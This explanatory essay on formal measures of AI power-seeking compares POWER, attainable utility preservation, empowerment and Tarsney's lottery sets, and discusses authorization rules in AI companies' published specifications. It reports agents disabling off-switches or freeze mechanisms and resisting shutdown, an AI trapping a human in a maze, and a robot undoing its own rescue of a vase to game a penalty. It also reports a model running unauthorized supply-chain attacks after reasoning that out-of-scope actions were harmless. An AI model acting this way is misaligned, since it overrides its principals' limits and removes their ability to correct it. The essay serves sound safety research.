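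| Office's strategy | Landlord's strategy | Office's POWER | Landlord's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspects the first | Always neglects the first | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inspects at random | Always neglects the first | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Inspects at random | Neglects one at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The office halves the landlord's POWER by switching to random inspections, although it acquires no new authority and its own POWER stays the same. Someone who tracked only the office's POWER would miss the change.

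The example illustrates a theorem that Stavrianos proves for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same amount. The players' total POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Away from equilibrium, two players may both be able to exploit the same mistake, so the total includes that opportunity twice. As players improve, they leave each other fewer of these opportunities, and POWER becomes scarce.

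This partly formalises how one agent's competence can disempower another, but the theorem assumes a constant-sum game, in which the players' interests conflict by definition. It therefore doesn't cover a careful landlord and a well-run office that both want safe houses. Stavrianos suspects that if all players had identical rewards, total POWER would equal the sum of the most each could have, but doesn't prove it. The definition also covers only a single round of play, so it can't represent suspending a licence today and restoring it next month.

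### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a human and an AI over many steps and gave them goals that were statistically unrelated instead of opposed. For each of many random goals, the human first learned the best policy in a fixed environment. They then froze that policy and trained the AI against it, giving the AI its own random goals. They justify this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so fast that people would seem to stand still. Finally, they used a two-agent version of POWER to calculate how well each agent could expect to do from every combination of positions.

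The maze had 31 cells, and either agent could be in any of them, which gives 961 joint positions. In one comparison, with γ at 0.1, the human stayed in the same cell while the AI's position changed. The human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where it had more ways to go. Across all joint positions, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo then repeated the calculation with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, and with more patient agents:

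| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The blocking rule made impatient agents less opposed and patient agents more opposed. The impatient agents both lost POWER when they stood side by side, so both did better apart. With patient agents, at a γ of 0.99, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The experimenters report, without publishing the data, that this effect appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above a γ of 0.9.

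Harris explained in a discussion of the results that the AI valued being able to trap someone by blocking the corridor but preferred not to, because standing at the entrance would restrict its own movement. An AI that holds an enforcement office avoids this restriction, because it can suspend a landlord's licence and remain free to do everything else.

The corridor result is better evidence about real offices than the correlations for agents that can share a cell. Those agents passed through each other, so the AI's position could affect the human's POWER only because the random goals rewarded the human for combinations of both agents' positions. That builds in a source of conflict that two agents with separate interests might not have. In the corridor, the AI could physically stop the human from leaving. Both results assume that the human never adapts. A landlord facing a new enforcement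 policy could appeal, sell up or organize with others, and would probably keep more POWER than the human in the experiments did. The experiments partly answer Thorstad, since competition arose without any hostile goals, but they provide little evidence about how far an AI would take it.

### An objective built on human power

Instead of measuring the AI's power and worrying about its side effects, one could measure people's power directly and have the AI increase it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes an objective of this kind. The AI considers many events that a person might want to bring about, and estimates the probability V that the person would succeed in each if they tried. The estimate allows for what people know, how well they reason and how others behave. A person's power W is then

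W = log₂ (sum over possible goals of V^ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. A landlord who can be sure of letting a flat or of keeping it empty has two certain outcomes and so 1 bit of power. Four certain outcomes would give 2 bits. Because ζ exceeds 1, unreliable options count for less. Suppose that letting the flat leads to either a steady rent or a suspension, with equal chances, and keeping it empty leads to either a fine or no fine, again with equal chances. With ζ at 2, the landlord's four half-certain outcomes add up to 1, which gives 0 bits. On this measure, arbitrary penalties can destroy a person's power even though the person still has a choice of what to do.

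The objective assigns each person a loss of 2^(−W) and, at any given moment, favours the smallest total. Someone with 0 bits has a loss of 1, someone with 1 bit has a loss of 1/2, and someone with 2 bits has a loss of 1/4, so an extra bit reduces the loss most for people who have few. Further adjustments discourage the AI from trading people's present power against their later power. As a precaution against errors in the objective, the AI also maximizes "softly", favouring actions with better scores without always taking the best one.

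The formula was designed to protect a person's last choice. If the office takes a landlord from 1 bit to 0, the total loss rises by 1/2, and no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. Gains to several people can:

| What the office does | Landlord's loss | Tenants' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a landlord from 1 bit to 0 and one tenant from 1 bit to 2 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
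| The same, with two tenants | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| The same, with three tenants | +0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Takes a landlord from 4 bits to 3 and saves one tenant from falling from 1 bit to 0 | +0.06 | −0.50 | −0.44 |

In the last row, a landlord with sixteen options loses half of them and a tenant keeps their only choice, which is what most people would want from a housing office. The third row is more troubling, because the office takes a landlord's last choice to give more choices to three tenants who already have one. The formula treats people anonymously, so it makes no difference whether the landlord broke a rule. The AI is also designed not to guess what people want, so the ability to let a flat with dangerous wiring counts as power, just like the ability to let a safe one. The case for stopping the landlord therefore has to rest on how the wiring would affect the tenants' options.

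Unlike POWER, this objective takes the landlords into account. But it doesn't depend on whether the city authorized the penalty, so an AI that followed it strictly might exceed its mandate whenever doing so gave a better total.

Part of the design concerns powers that the AI never uses. The AI models people as cautious, which means they act as if it will take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. A landlord might put off repairs for fear of a suspension that the AI doesn't intend to order. The AI can increase the landlord's power by committing to published rules, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

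### Who controls the office

Multi-agent POWER does not capture such fears if the office's strategy is harmless. Suppose a landlord with random goals can let a flat or keep it empty, but must keep it empty while the licence is suspended. The landlord's POWER is 2/3 with a licence and 1/2 without one. If the office could suspend the licence at any moment but its strategy is never to do so, the landlord's POWER is still 2/3. If the office uses the strategy that is worst for the landlord, it is 1/2. The difference of 1/6 measures how exposed the landlord is to the office, but does not show who decides whether the office will act.

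In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an agent dominates a person in some choice to the extent that it has a power to interfere which the person doesn't control. On this view, a slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never gives an order. Interference without domination is also possible. In Pettit's example, someone gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the friend is interfering, but on terms the drinker set.

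No landlord could have that sort of personal control over a public office, and an office that needed each landlord's consent would be useless. Pettit argues that the people subject to a government's power should share control of it equally and be able to contest its decisions. Losing a fair vote or appeal is then bad luck and doesn't put the loser under someone else's will.

An office can be completely answerable to its principal and still fail this test. Suppose the city council reviews every suspension, can reverse any it dislikes and can dismiss the AI within the hour, and the AI obeys every instruction. Many of the landlords still have no control over the council or the AI, because they live outside the city and have no vote there, and the council has closed the tribunal. The AI's position is similar to that of colonial governors who answered to a ministry at home and not to the people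 they governed.

Giving the council more control over the AI would not help these landlords. It could make their position worse, because an AI that carries out every order immediately would not delay an unjust one, as reluctant human officials sometimes do. A tribunal that could overturn suspensions at a landlord's request would help, as would a vote. Under Pettit's test, closing the tribunal is therefore a serious loss for the landlords, even if the AI could have closed it at any time and its POWER did not rise.

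## Three other measures and where they disagree

POWER gives a steward and a thief with the same fund the same score, and it ranks keeping the fund above spending it. Three other measures might do better. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an AI for changing what it can achieve. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions determine later states, whatever its goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares the sets of results an agent could bring about in two situations, and sometimes neither situation ranks above the other.

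### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often specify a reward badly and correct it later. By then a factory robot may have broken equipment that the correct goal requires. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, therefore has the AI pursue its task while changing its ability to pursue other goals as little as possible. The designer supplies these other goals, called auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the AI could attain for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible for that goal. The penalty is

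penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The AI maximizes its task reward minus λ (lambda) times a scaled version of this penalty. A higher λ makes it more cautious.

Suppose the relief-fund AI has five auxiliary goals, one for each outcome: A, B, C, N and keeping the fund. Each goal has reward 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. We take the limit as γ approaches 1, normalize the values so that securing an outcome forever has value 1, and divide the penalty by five to get the average per goal.

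If the charity's offer expires today, doing nothing leads to N, where the AI can achieve only the goal that nothing gets funded. Accepting puts all five goals within reach, which raises four values from 0 to 1, so the penalty averaged over the five goals is 4/5. Seizing the fund during the one minute when the safe is open carries the same penalty, because the AI would otherwise end up in N. Once the AI has the fund, doing nothing means keeping it, so the penalty for holding it is 0. Paying for clean water and returning the money each lower four values from 1 to 0, so the penalty for either is 4/5.

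AUP penalizes the absolute value of a change in ability, so losses count as much as gains. A steward that accepts the fund and buys clean water incurs the penalty twice, once for receiving the money and once for spending it, while a hoarder incurs it only for receiving the money. AUP therefore discourages administering a budget, since that involves spending it.

The comparison with doing nothing also makes the penalty depend on how the charity hands over the money. If the grant arrives in the AI's account unless the AI refuses it, accepting it carries no penalty and refusing it carries a penalty of 4/5. Similarly, if the safe stays open indefinitely, an AI that does nothing today can still steal tomorrow, so stealing today carries almost no penalty when γ is near 1.

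In their experiments, Turner and colleagues divide the summed penalty by the total value the AI would have across the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, rather than taking a plain average. In the relief fund example, this total is 1 when the offer is about to lapse and 5 once the AI holds the money, so the scaled penalty is 4 for accepting and 4/5 for spending. Suppose the AI earns a reward of 1 for paying for clean water, and λ is 0.67, their default setting. An AI that already holds the fund loses 0.54 by paying, which is less than the reward, so it pays. An AI that has only the offer would lose another 2.68 by accepting, so it declines, and the charity could get it to pay for the water only by giving it the fund without asking it to accept.

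One could also replace "doing nothing now" with another point of comparison. Turner and colleagues consider the state in which the AI started and the state that would have resulted if it had never acted. If the AI starts on the day of the offer, with all five outcomes still attainable, the average penalties are as follows:

| Action | Compared with doing nothing now | Compared with never having acted | Compared with the starting state |
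|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the expiring offer | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Letting it lapse | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Holding the fund | 0 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Paying for A | 4/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Returning the money | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 |

A charity might prefer the middle column, where holding a grant carries a larger penalty than spending it and returning it carries none. But measuring the penalty against what would have happened if the AI had never acted gives it an incentive to undo good work. In one of the 2019 experiments, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact. The robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a relief-fund AI rewarded for accepting grants could accept one and then return it.

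### A test with an off-switch

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses, even though designers may not mind an AI becoming better able to pursue the correct goal. They do so because designers must also be able to carry out the correction. An AI that hides from an engineer who is about to switch it off loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. A penalty on gains would, because the AI has more abilities than it would if it were off.

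The test used a small grid world called Correction. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is for it to leave the task unfinished. The AUP agent had thirty auxiliary goals with random rewards and planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. None of these goals gave the switch special importance.

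Four other grids tested whether the same agents would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet already moving towards someone. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Accepts shutdown | Failures in the other grids |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | None |
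| Ordinary learner with no penalty | No | Crate, person |
| AUP counting losses only | No | None |
| AUP looking only one step ahead | No | None |
| AUP compared with the starting state | No | Pallet |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Yes | Vase |
| Relative reachability | No | Vase |

The one-step version failed because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second. If the auxiliary goal is simply to stay on, disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. The penalty would be 250, at the experiment's γ of 0.996, if the comparison were with actually being off, and looking several steps ahead restores this larger penalty.

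By the same reasoning, if the charity were about to freeze the relief fund, the AI would incur a penalty of 4/5 for blocking the freeze and none for letting it happen. This is encouraging, but the experiment covers only a shutdown that is already on its way. Suppose instead that the AI is certain the charity has no plans to freeze the account. The AI could then disable the freeze mechanism, removing the charity's control in advance, without any penalty. It would have kept the account even if it had done nothing, so none of the five values would change.

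*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) protects the off-switch with a term separate from AUP. Its AI has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and its task. The AUP term averages over auxiliary goals, like the figures above, and uses the AI's beliefs about the state, so it also works where the AI can't observe everything. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an AI maximizing this combination always waits for a person's decision and leaves the switch working. The AUP term adds general caution, but the AI's obedience doesn't depend on it.

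*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent did its work across four tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing but penalizes only negative changes. In the relief fund, that would remove the penalty on accepting and seizing and leave the penalty on spending at 4/5. Penalizing only gains would instead penalize accepting and seizing but not spending, which suits a charity that fears accumulation more than waste.

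In his dissertation, Turner formalizes the problem of side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI maximizes its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This helps explain the measures' results for the relief fund. If the charity hasn't yet chosen between water, shelters and a clinic, the AI should hold the money. The penalty on spending becomes a defect once the charity has decided.

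AUP has a different problem in the enforcement office. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. With one auxiliary goal for each of the eight lists of penalties, an AI that suspends a licence it can later restore can still reach all eight lists, so AUP penalises the suspension very little when γ is near 1. AUP would therefore discourage an AI from funding a clinic but not from suspending a landlord's licence.

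### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from information theory and needs no reward functions. In an appendix to their paper on POWER, Turner and colleagues follow an overview by Christoph Salge and co-workers and define empowerment as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its observations n steps later. Mutual information measures how much someone who saw only the later state could infer about what the agent did. The maximum, taken over all ways of choosing actions, is the capacity of a channel from actions to later states. In a deterministic world with a finite number of states, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and observe.

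An AI that holds the relief fund can reach any of five states in one step, so its empowerment is log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits. After paying for clean water it can reach only one, so its empowerment is log₂(1), or 0. A thief with the fund also has 2.32 bits. If an auditor has an even chance of recovering the money before the AI's next action takes effect, empowerment drops to 1 bit, because half the time the result doesn't depend on what the AI chose.

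Empowerment is defined without goals, so it doesn't depend on a distribution over them. If A, B and C always carried the same reward, POWER at G would drop from 5/6 to 3/4, while empowerment would stay at 2.32 bits. But the modeller still decides what counts as a separate state. Splitting clean water into ten villages raises empowerment to 3.81 bits, just as it raised POWER to 14/15.

Turner and colleagues object that the horizon n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. In the relief fund example, the result depends on n. The AI can be in G or N one step after the offer, so its empowerment at the offer is 1 bit when n = 1. It can be in any of five states after two steps, which gives 2.32 bits when n = 2. Accepting the fund therefore raises empowerment at the first horizon and leaves it unchanged at the second.

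Empowerment does not always converge as the horizon grows. Suppose the enforcement AI sends its inspector to one of four districts on odd-numbered days and must bring the inspector back to headquarters on even-numbered days. Starting from headquarters, empowerment is 2 bits at every odd horizon and 0 at every even one, so it has no limit. POWER does have a limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' last objection to empowerment is that agents with unequal control can have equal empowerment. Suppose a relief AI funds either water or shelters in spring, and either a clinic or a school in autumn. Under one contract the spring choice fixes the autumn one, and under another the AI chooses freely both times. Both contracts give 1 bit for each season, although only the second lets the AI pick the better project in each. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring capacity over whole sequences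 of states could fix this, which here would give 1 bit for the first contract and 2 bits for the second. They prefer POWER because it is built on optimal value, which is more a reason of convenience within their framework than a proof that empowerment measures the wrong thing.

The two approaches also give an AI opposite incentives. Dario Amodei and co-authors once considered preventing side effects by minimizing an agent's empowerment, on the intuition that an agent with more control tends to have larger effects. That rule would favour spending or returning the relief fund, since either reduces empowerment to 0, and would penalize holding it most. AUP penalizes spending or returning the fund but not holding it.

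### Comparing sets of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney doesn't assign power a number. In his decision trees, each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent can also mix strategies at random. Its power at a given point depends on the set of lotteries available from there. He compares two situations, X and Y, in several ways:

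- Inclusion: X gives more power if it offers every lottery that Y offers and at least one other.
- Interiority: X gives more power if all of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set, so that from any of them the agent could shift a little probability in any direction.
- Permuted inclusion: X gives more power if, after some consistent swapping of outcomes, its set includes Y's and at least one other lottery.

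The relief fund example can be modeled as a finite tree if it ends after a year and "still holding the fund" counts as a fifth outcome. An AI that accepts can bring about any of the five outcomes with certainty, and by randomizing it can produce any lottery over them. An AI that declines gets N for certain, which is also available after accepting, so accepting ranks above declining by inclusion.

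Accepting doesn't rank above declining by interiority, because declining already gives N a probability of 1. An AI that wants nothing to be funded gains nothing by accepting. With independent random goals, N is the best outcome a fifth of the time. If the AI tosses a coin in those cases, it accepts nine times out of ten overall. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely, but not certain, to choose the option that ranks higher by inclusion.

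If declining instead meant that the charity picked one of the five outcomes at random, accepting would also rank higher by interiority. Whatever the AI wanted, it could use the fund to do better than a random pick. By Tarsney's second proposition, almost every agent with random goals would then accept, and would take at least some small risk to do so.

Under inclusion, accepting the money and stealing it give equal power if both lead to the same five outcomes. If the outcomes also record where the money came from, the two sets have no lottery in common, and inclusion doesn't rank them. Permuted inclusion makes them equal again by swapping each stolen outcome with its granted counterpart. So describing outcomes in more detail can distinguish stealing from accepting under inclusion, but it doesn't show that either gives more power.

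Tarsney uses "absolute power" for the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The relief-fund AI has it in this model, but only because the model's five outcomes all concern the fund. More than one agent can have absolute power at once. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, so any of them could get any pizza. A charity and an AI that carries out its instructions could both have absolute power over the fund, provided the charity would also accept the AI's own choices. Power becomes at least partly competitive when they want different things and neither defers.

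### Posts that cost something to take

Real appointments usually involve giving something up. Suppose the AI can accept the relief fund only if it abandons a vaccination scheme, D, which it could otherwise complete. Its options are A, B, C, N or keeping the fund if it accepts, and N or D if it declines. Neither set includes the other, so inclusion doesn't rank the two choices. POWER ranks accepting higher, at 5/6 compared with 2/3 for declining, when goals are random and γ is 1.

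In this case, the lack of a ranking seems too cautious. If we swap D with A, everything available after declining is also available after accepting, so accepting ranks higher by permuted inclusion. Its average optimal value is therefore at least as high under every distribution that treats the outcomes alike, so POWER's ranking doesn't depend on drawing rewards independently. With independent random rewards, an AI would accept three times out of four.

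Tarsney himself says that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank real options, because most choices involve trade-offs. A principal could use inclusion to judge almost no appointments, not even one where an AI gave up one small scheme in exchange for a national budget.

But sometimes assigning a number implies knowledge that nobody has. To adapt the example in Tarsney's fifth proposition, suppose a charity offers an AI a choice of two seats on the committee that controls the fund. The veto seat lets it rule out one of the five outcomes, after which a fair draw picks among the other four. The promoter's seat lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7, with the other four at 1/7 each.

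| Goals of the AI | Value of the veto seat | Value of the promoter's seat |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others worth 1 | 1 | 6/7 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Independent random rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.583 | 0.595 |

An AI that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that cares about a single project prefers the promoter's seat. With random rewards, POWER ranks the promoter's seat slightly higher, but a modeller who thought most AIs were easy to please would get the opposite result. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can correctly predict the more likely choice for all such distributions of rewards. "No ranking" is the better answer for these two seats, because it shows that the charity needs to know more about the AI's goals, but POWER's answer is better in the vaccination case.

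A principal could sensibly calculate POWER first and then check permuted inclusion. If they agree, the ranking holds across all distributions that treat the outcomes alike. If permuted inclusion gives no ranking, the principal should attribute the difference in POWER to the chosen distribution until someone shows otherwise. Even agreement doesn't show whether a grant is safe, because permuted inclusion treats funding a clinic and funding a militia as interchangeable outcomes.

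### Verdicts on the relief fund

POWER, empowerment and inclusion give the same results for all five actions in the simple version of the example, which suggests that the preference for holding over spending isn't specific to Turner's formula. All three measure what the AI could still do, and spending the fund reduces that. AUP differs from them on spending and returning because it measures change in either direction. None of the four distinguishes accepting from seizing.

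The table assumes that the offer and the chance to steal both expire, that a theft would succeed, and that the outcomes don't record where the money came from. POWER is calculated for random goals at γ = 1, and empowerment is calculated one step ahead. Where a cell compares two figures, the first is for the action and the second is for the alternative.

| Action and alternative | POWER | Average AUP penalty | Empowerment in bits | Inclusion |
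|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting, or letting the offer lapse | 5/6 against 1/2 | 4/5 | 2.32 against 0 | More power |
| Seizing, or letting the chance pass | 5/6 against 1/2 | 4/5 | 2.32 against 0 | More power |
| Holding, or paying for A | 5/6 against 1/2 | 0 | 2.32 against 0 | More power |
| Paying for A, or holding | 1/2 against 5/6 | 4/5 | 0 against 2.32 | Less power |
| Returning the money, or holding | 1/2 against 5/6 | 4/5 | 0 against 2.32 | Less power |

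## Definitions that make authorization part of power-seeking

POWER, attainable utility preservation, empowerment and inclusion treat accepting the relief fund the same as seizing it. Other definitions distinguish the two by whether anyone intended or permitted the AI's gain.

### Power that nobody intended the AI to have

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes misaligned power-seeking as an AI actively trying "to gain and maintain power in ways that designers didn't intend" because something is wrong with its objectives. The condition about objectives excludes mistakes. An AI that buys the wrong share while trying to make money for its owner causes an unintended loss, but it was pursuing the right objective badly. Similarly, a relief-fund AI that mistypes an account number and sends the money somewhere only it can reach has not sought power.

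Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from another kind of harmful behaviour with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one during certain storms. People may suffer badly, yet the AI isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its planning, or if it resisted people's attempts to take the grid away. Resisting counts even though the designers put the AI in charge of the grid, so the definition can cover keeping granted authority after people try to revoke it, as well as taking power that was never granted.

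Suppose we replace the designers' intentions with the charity's permission, and use POWER to measure what the AI gains or keeps. The charity's mandate covers projects A and B but not C. With random goals and γ at 1, and with offers and chances that expire, the relief fund gives these verdicts:

| Action and alternative | POWER | Permitted? | Unauthorized power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the fund, or letting the offer lapse | 5/6 against 1/2 | Yes | No |
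| Seizing the fund, or letting the chance pass | 5/6 against 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Holding a reserve on the charity's orders, or paying for A | 5/6 against 1/2 | Yes | No |
| Keeping the money after the charity asks for it back, or returning it | 5/6 against 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Paying for C, or holding the fund | 1/2 against 5/6 | No | No |

Four of the rows have identical POWER figures, so their verdicts depend only on the charity's permission. An AI that pays for C misuses the charity's money but ends up with fewer options, so it breaks its mandate without seeking power. A definition based on authorization therefore still needs a measure of power, or it would put every breach of the rules in the same category.

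Intention is harder to establish than the table suggests. AlphaGo's designers intended it to play the board game Go well, but did not foresee all its moves. Designers might also expect an AI to seek power that they don't want it to have, and release it anyway. Carlsmith counts such power-seeking as unintended, but concedes that this choice isn't especially principled. Sometimes designers have no relevant intention. For example, nobody who designs a robot decides how it should react to an asteroid impact. He suggests that in such cases one could ask whether the behaviour would be unwanted. Permission can be unclear in a similar way. If the charity's mandate doesn't mention lending the money out at interest, the charity may have meant to rule it out or may never have thought of it.

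Carlsmith also measures alignment against the intentions of the designers, who may not be the principal. If a company built an AI to skim money from charities and it did, the AI would be aligned with its maker, even though the charity would call it theft. When a charity delegates a budget to an AI, the relevant permission is the charity's, within any limits the maker has set.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes rogue behaviour as seeking power in "problematic and unintended ways", and asks when it would be rational for an AI. The word "problematic" excludes unintended gains in power that do no harm, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as problematic. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and disappear with about $10 million. She weighs how content she is with her job, how much she wants money she would have to spend in hiding, how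 much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

Suppose the relief-fund AI values honest administration at 6, successfully diverting the money at 8 (after allowing for the lies it would take), and getting caught at 0. Diverting the money is then its better option only if the chance of success is above 3/4. The grant could make the AI more or less likely to divert the money. It gives the AI a legitimate way to get some of what it wants, which makes diversion less attractive, but it also gives the AI access to the charity's accounts, which makes diversion more likely to succeed.

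### Written rules on scope and resources

AI companies have turned similar ideas into instructions for their models. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, allowed a model to pursue only goals that its instructions entailed. The model could not make a goal of preserving itself, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources, and could consider these only as a means of following its instructions.

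This rule concerns the reason for an action. Two AIs could ask the charity for the same extra money, one because the wells cost more than expected and the other because it wanted a larger budget for its own sake. Only the second AI would break the rule, but the two requests might look the same from outside.

OpenAI also told its models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal of their own. An AI in charge of the enforcement office could suspend a landlord's licence because the city had given it that job, but a chatbot that learned of the landlord's conduct while helping a tenant write a letter could not set out to punish him.

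For longer tasks, OpenAI required the model and the user to agree on a scope that specified which sub-goals the model could pursue, which costs and side effects the user accepted, and when the model had to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model confirms a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and use of the user's saved travel account before buying anything. The model had to stay within the scope even if it believed that going further would be better for the user. Every scope had to include a time after which the model would stop acting until the user confirmed a new scope. OpenAI prohibited hacking, deception, resource acquisition and the creation of sub-agents unless the model's instructions explicitly authorized them.

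OpenAI revised these rules on 29 October 2026, adding clearer guidance on authorization and support for human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The new edition keeps a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the limits, companies that build applications work within them, and users work within the limits set by both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain fundamentally unchanged, but notes that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. This may matter little in practice, since users could already accept side effects when they agreed a scope, but the limits on side effects now depend more on exactly what the user has permitted.

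Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published in January 2026, gives priority to oversight. Anthropic wants its Claude models not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for instance by ignoring an instruction to stop, even when the model is confident that it is right. An AI that prevented the charity from freezing the relief fund would break this rule even if it had received the fund through a valid grant.

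Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, because people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. For the relief fund, an auditor can check a spending cap in minutes, but the charity's own board might argue about whether the AI showed good judgement in keeping back a fifth of the money for the next flood.

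### Counting breaches of scope

A written scope lets evaluators test an AI without first deciding what power is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did.

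In some of the tests, the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment, but Astra still attacked unlisted targets. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. An AI that reasoned this way about the relief fund could lend the money out because the mandate didn't mention loans. A rule forbidding everything unlisted is meant to prevent this, but the tests show that stating the rule isn't enough to make a model follow it.

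AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the released product would do the same. They also measure breaches of scope rather than power-seeking. The two overlap here, since a successful supply-chain attack can give the attacker control of other people's machines. But an AI that posts one unauthorized comment on a website breaches its scope and gains almost nothing. An AI can also gain a great deal of access without breaching its scope, as when a company authorizes it to break into the company's own network.

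Whether a model keeps to its authorized scope has already helped to decide a release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after internal tests found that it did not reliably keep to that scope.

### The argument that clears the steward

A defender of the relief-fund AI could now argue as follows:

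1. Power-seeking by an AI is worrying only if its principal did not authorize it.
2. The charity authorized the AI to hold the relief fund and to spend it on the projects.
3. Therefore, when the AI holds the fund and spends it on the projects, this is not worrying power-seeking.

The conclusion follows from the premises and seems right in the ordinary case, but it covers only what the charity authorized. The argument wouldn't apply if the AI used its position to read the staff's email, because permission to hold a fund doesn't extend to everything that holding it makes possible.

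Four cases challenge two of the argument's premises. We can reject the premise about worrying power-seeking if the principal can authorize a gain that should still worry us, and the premise about the charity if a signature or an account setting doesn't always amount to authorization.

### Asking openly for a larger budget

The relief-fund AI writes to the charity, explains truthfully that a school could reopen if the fund were larger, and asks for the money. The charity can refuse. The AI does nothing unauthorized, and OpenAI's 2025 rules even required a model to notify the user and seek approval when a broader scope would substantially improve the results.

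Suppose the AI can ask the charity only today, and there is a 50% chance that the charity will say yes, which would add the school as a sixth outcome. If the AI asks, its expected POWER is the average of 6/7 and 5/6, or about 0.845, compared with 5/6, or about 0.833, if it stays silent. Asking is therefore POWER-seeking relative to staying silent, even though a conscientious treasurer would ask. The authorization test handles this case better because the charity keeps the decision.

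The objection is that an AI can get a great deal by asking. If the charity agreed to forty successive increases of 2 per cent, the fund would more than double, and the board might never have considered whether it wanted that. Asking too often can also make approval a weaker check. OpenAI warned that users could start approving every request automatically if the AI's scope were so narrow that it needed constant confirmation. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include unintended increases in people's reliance on an AI, which a steady flow of helpful, honest requests might cause.

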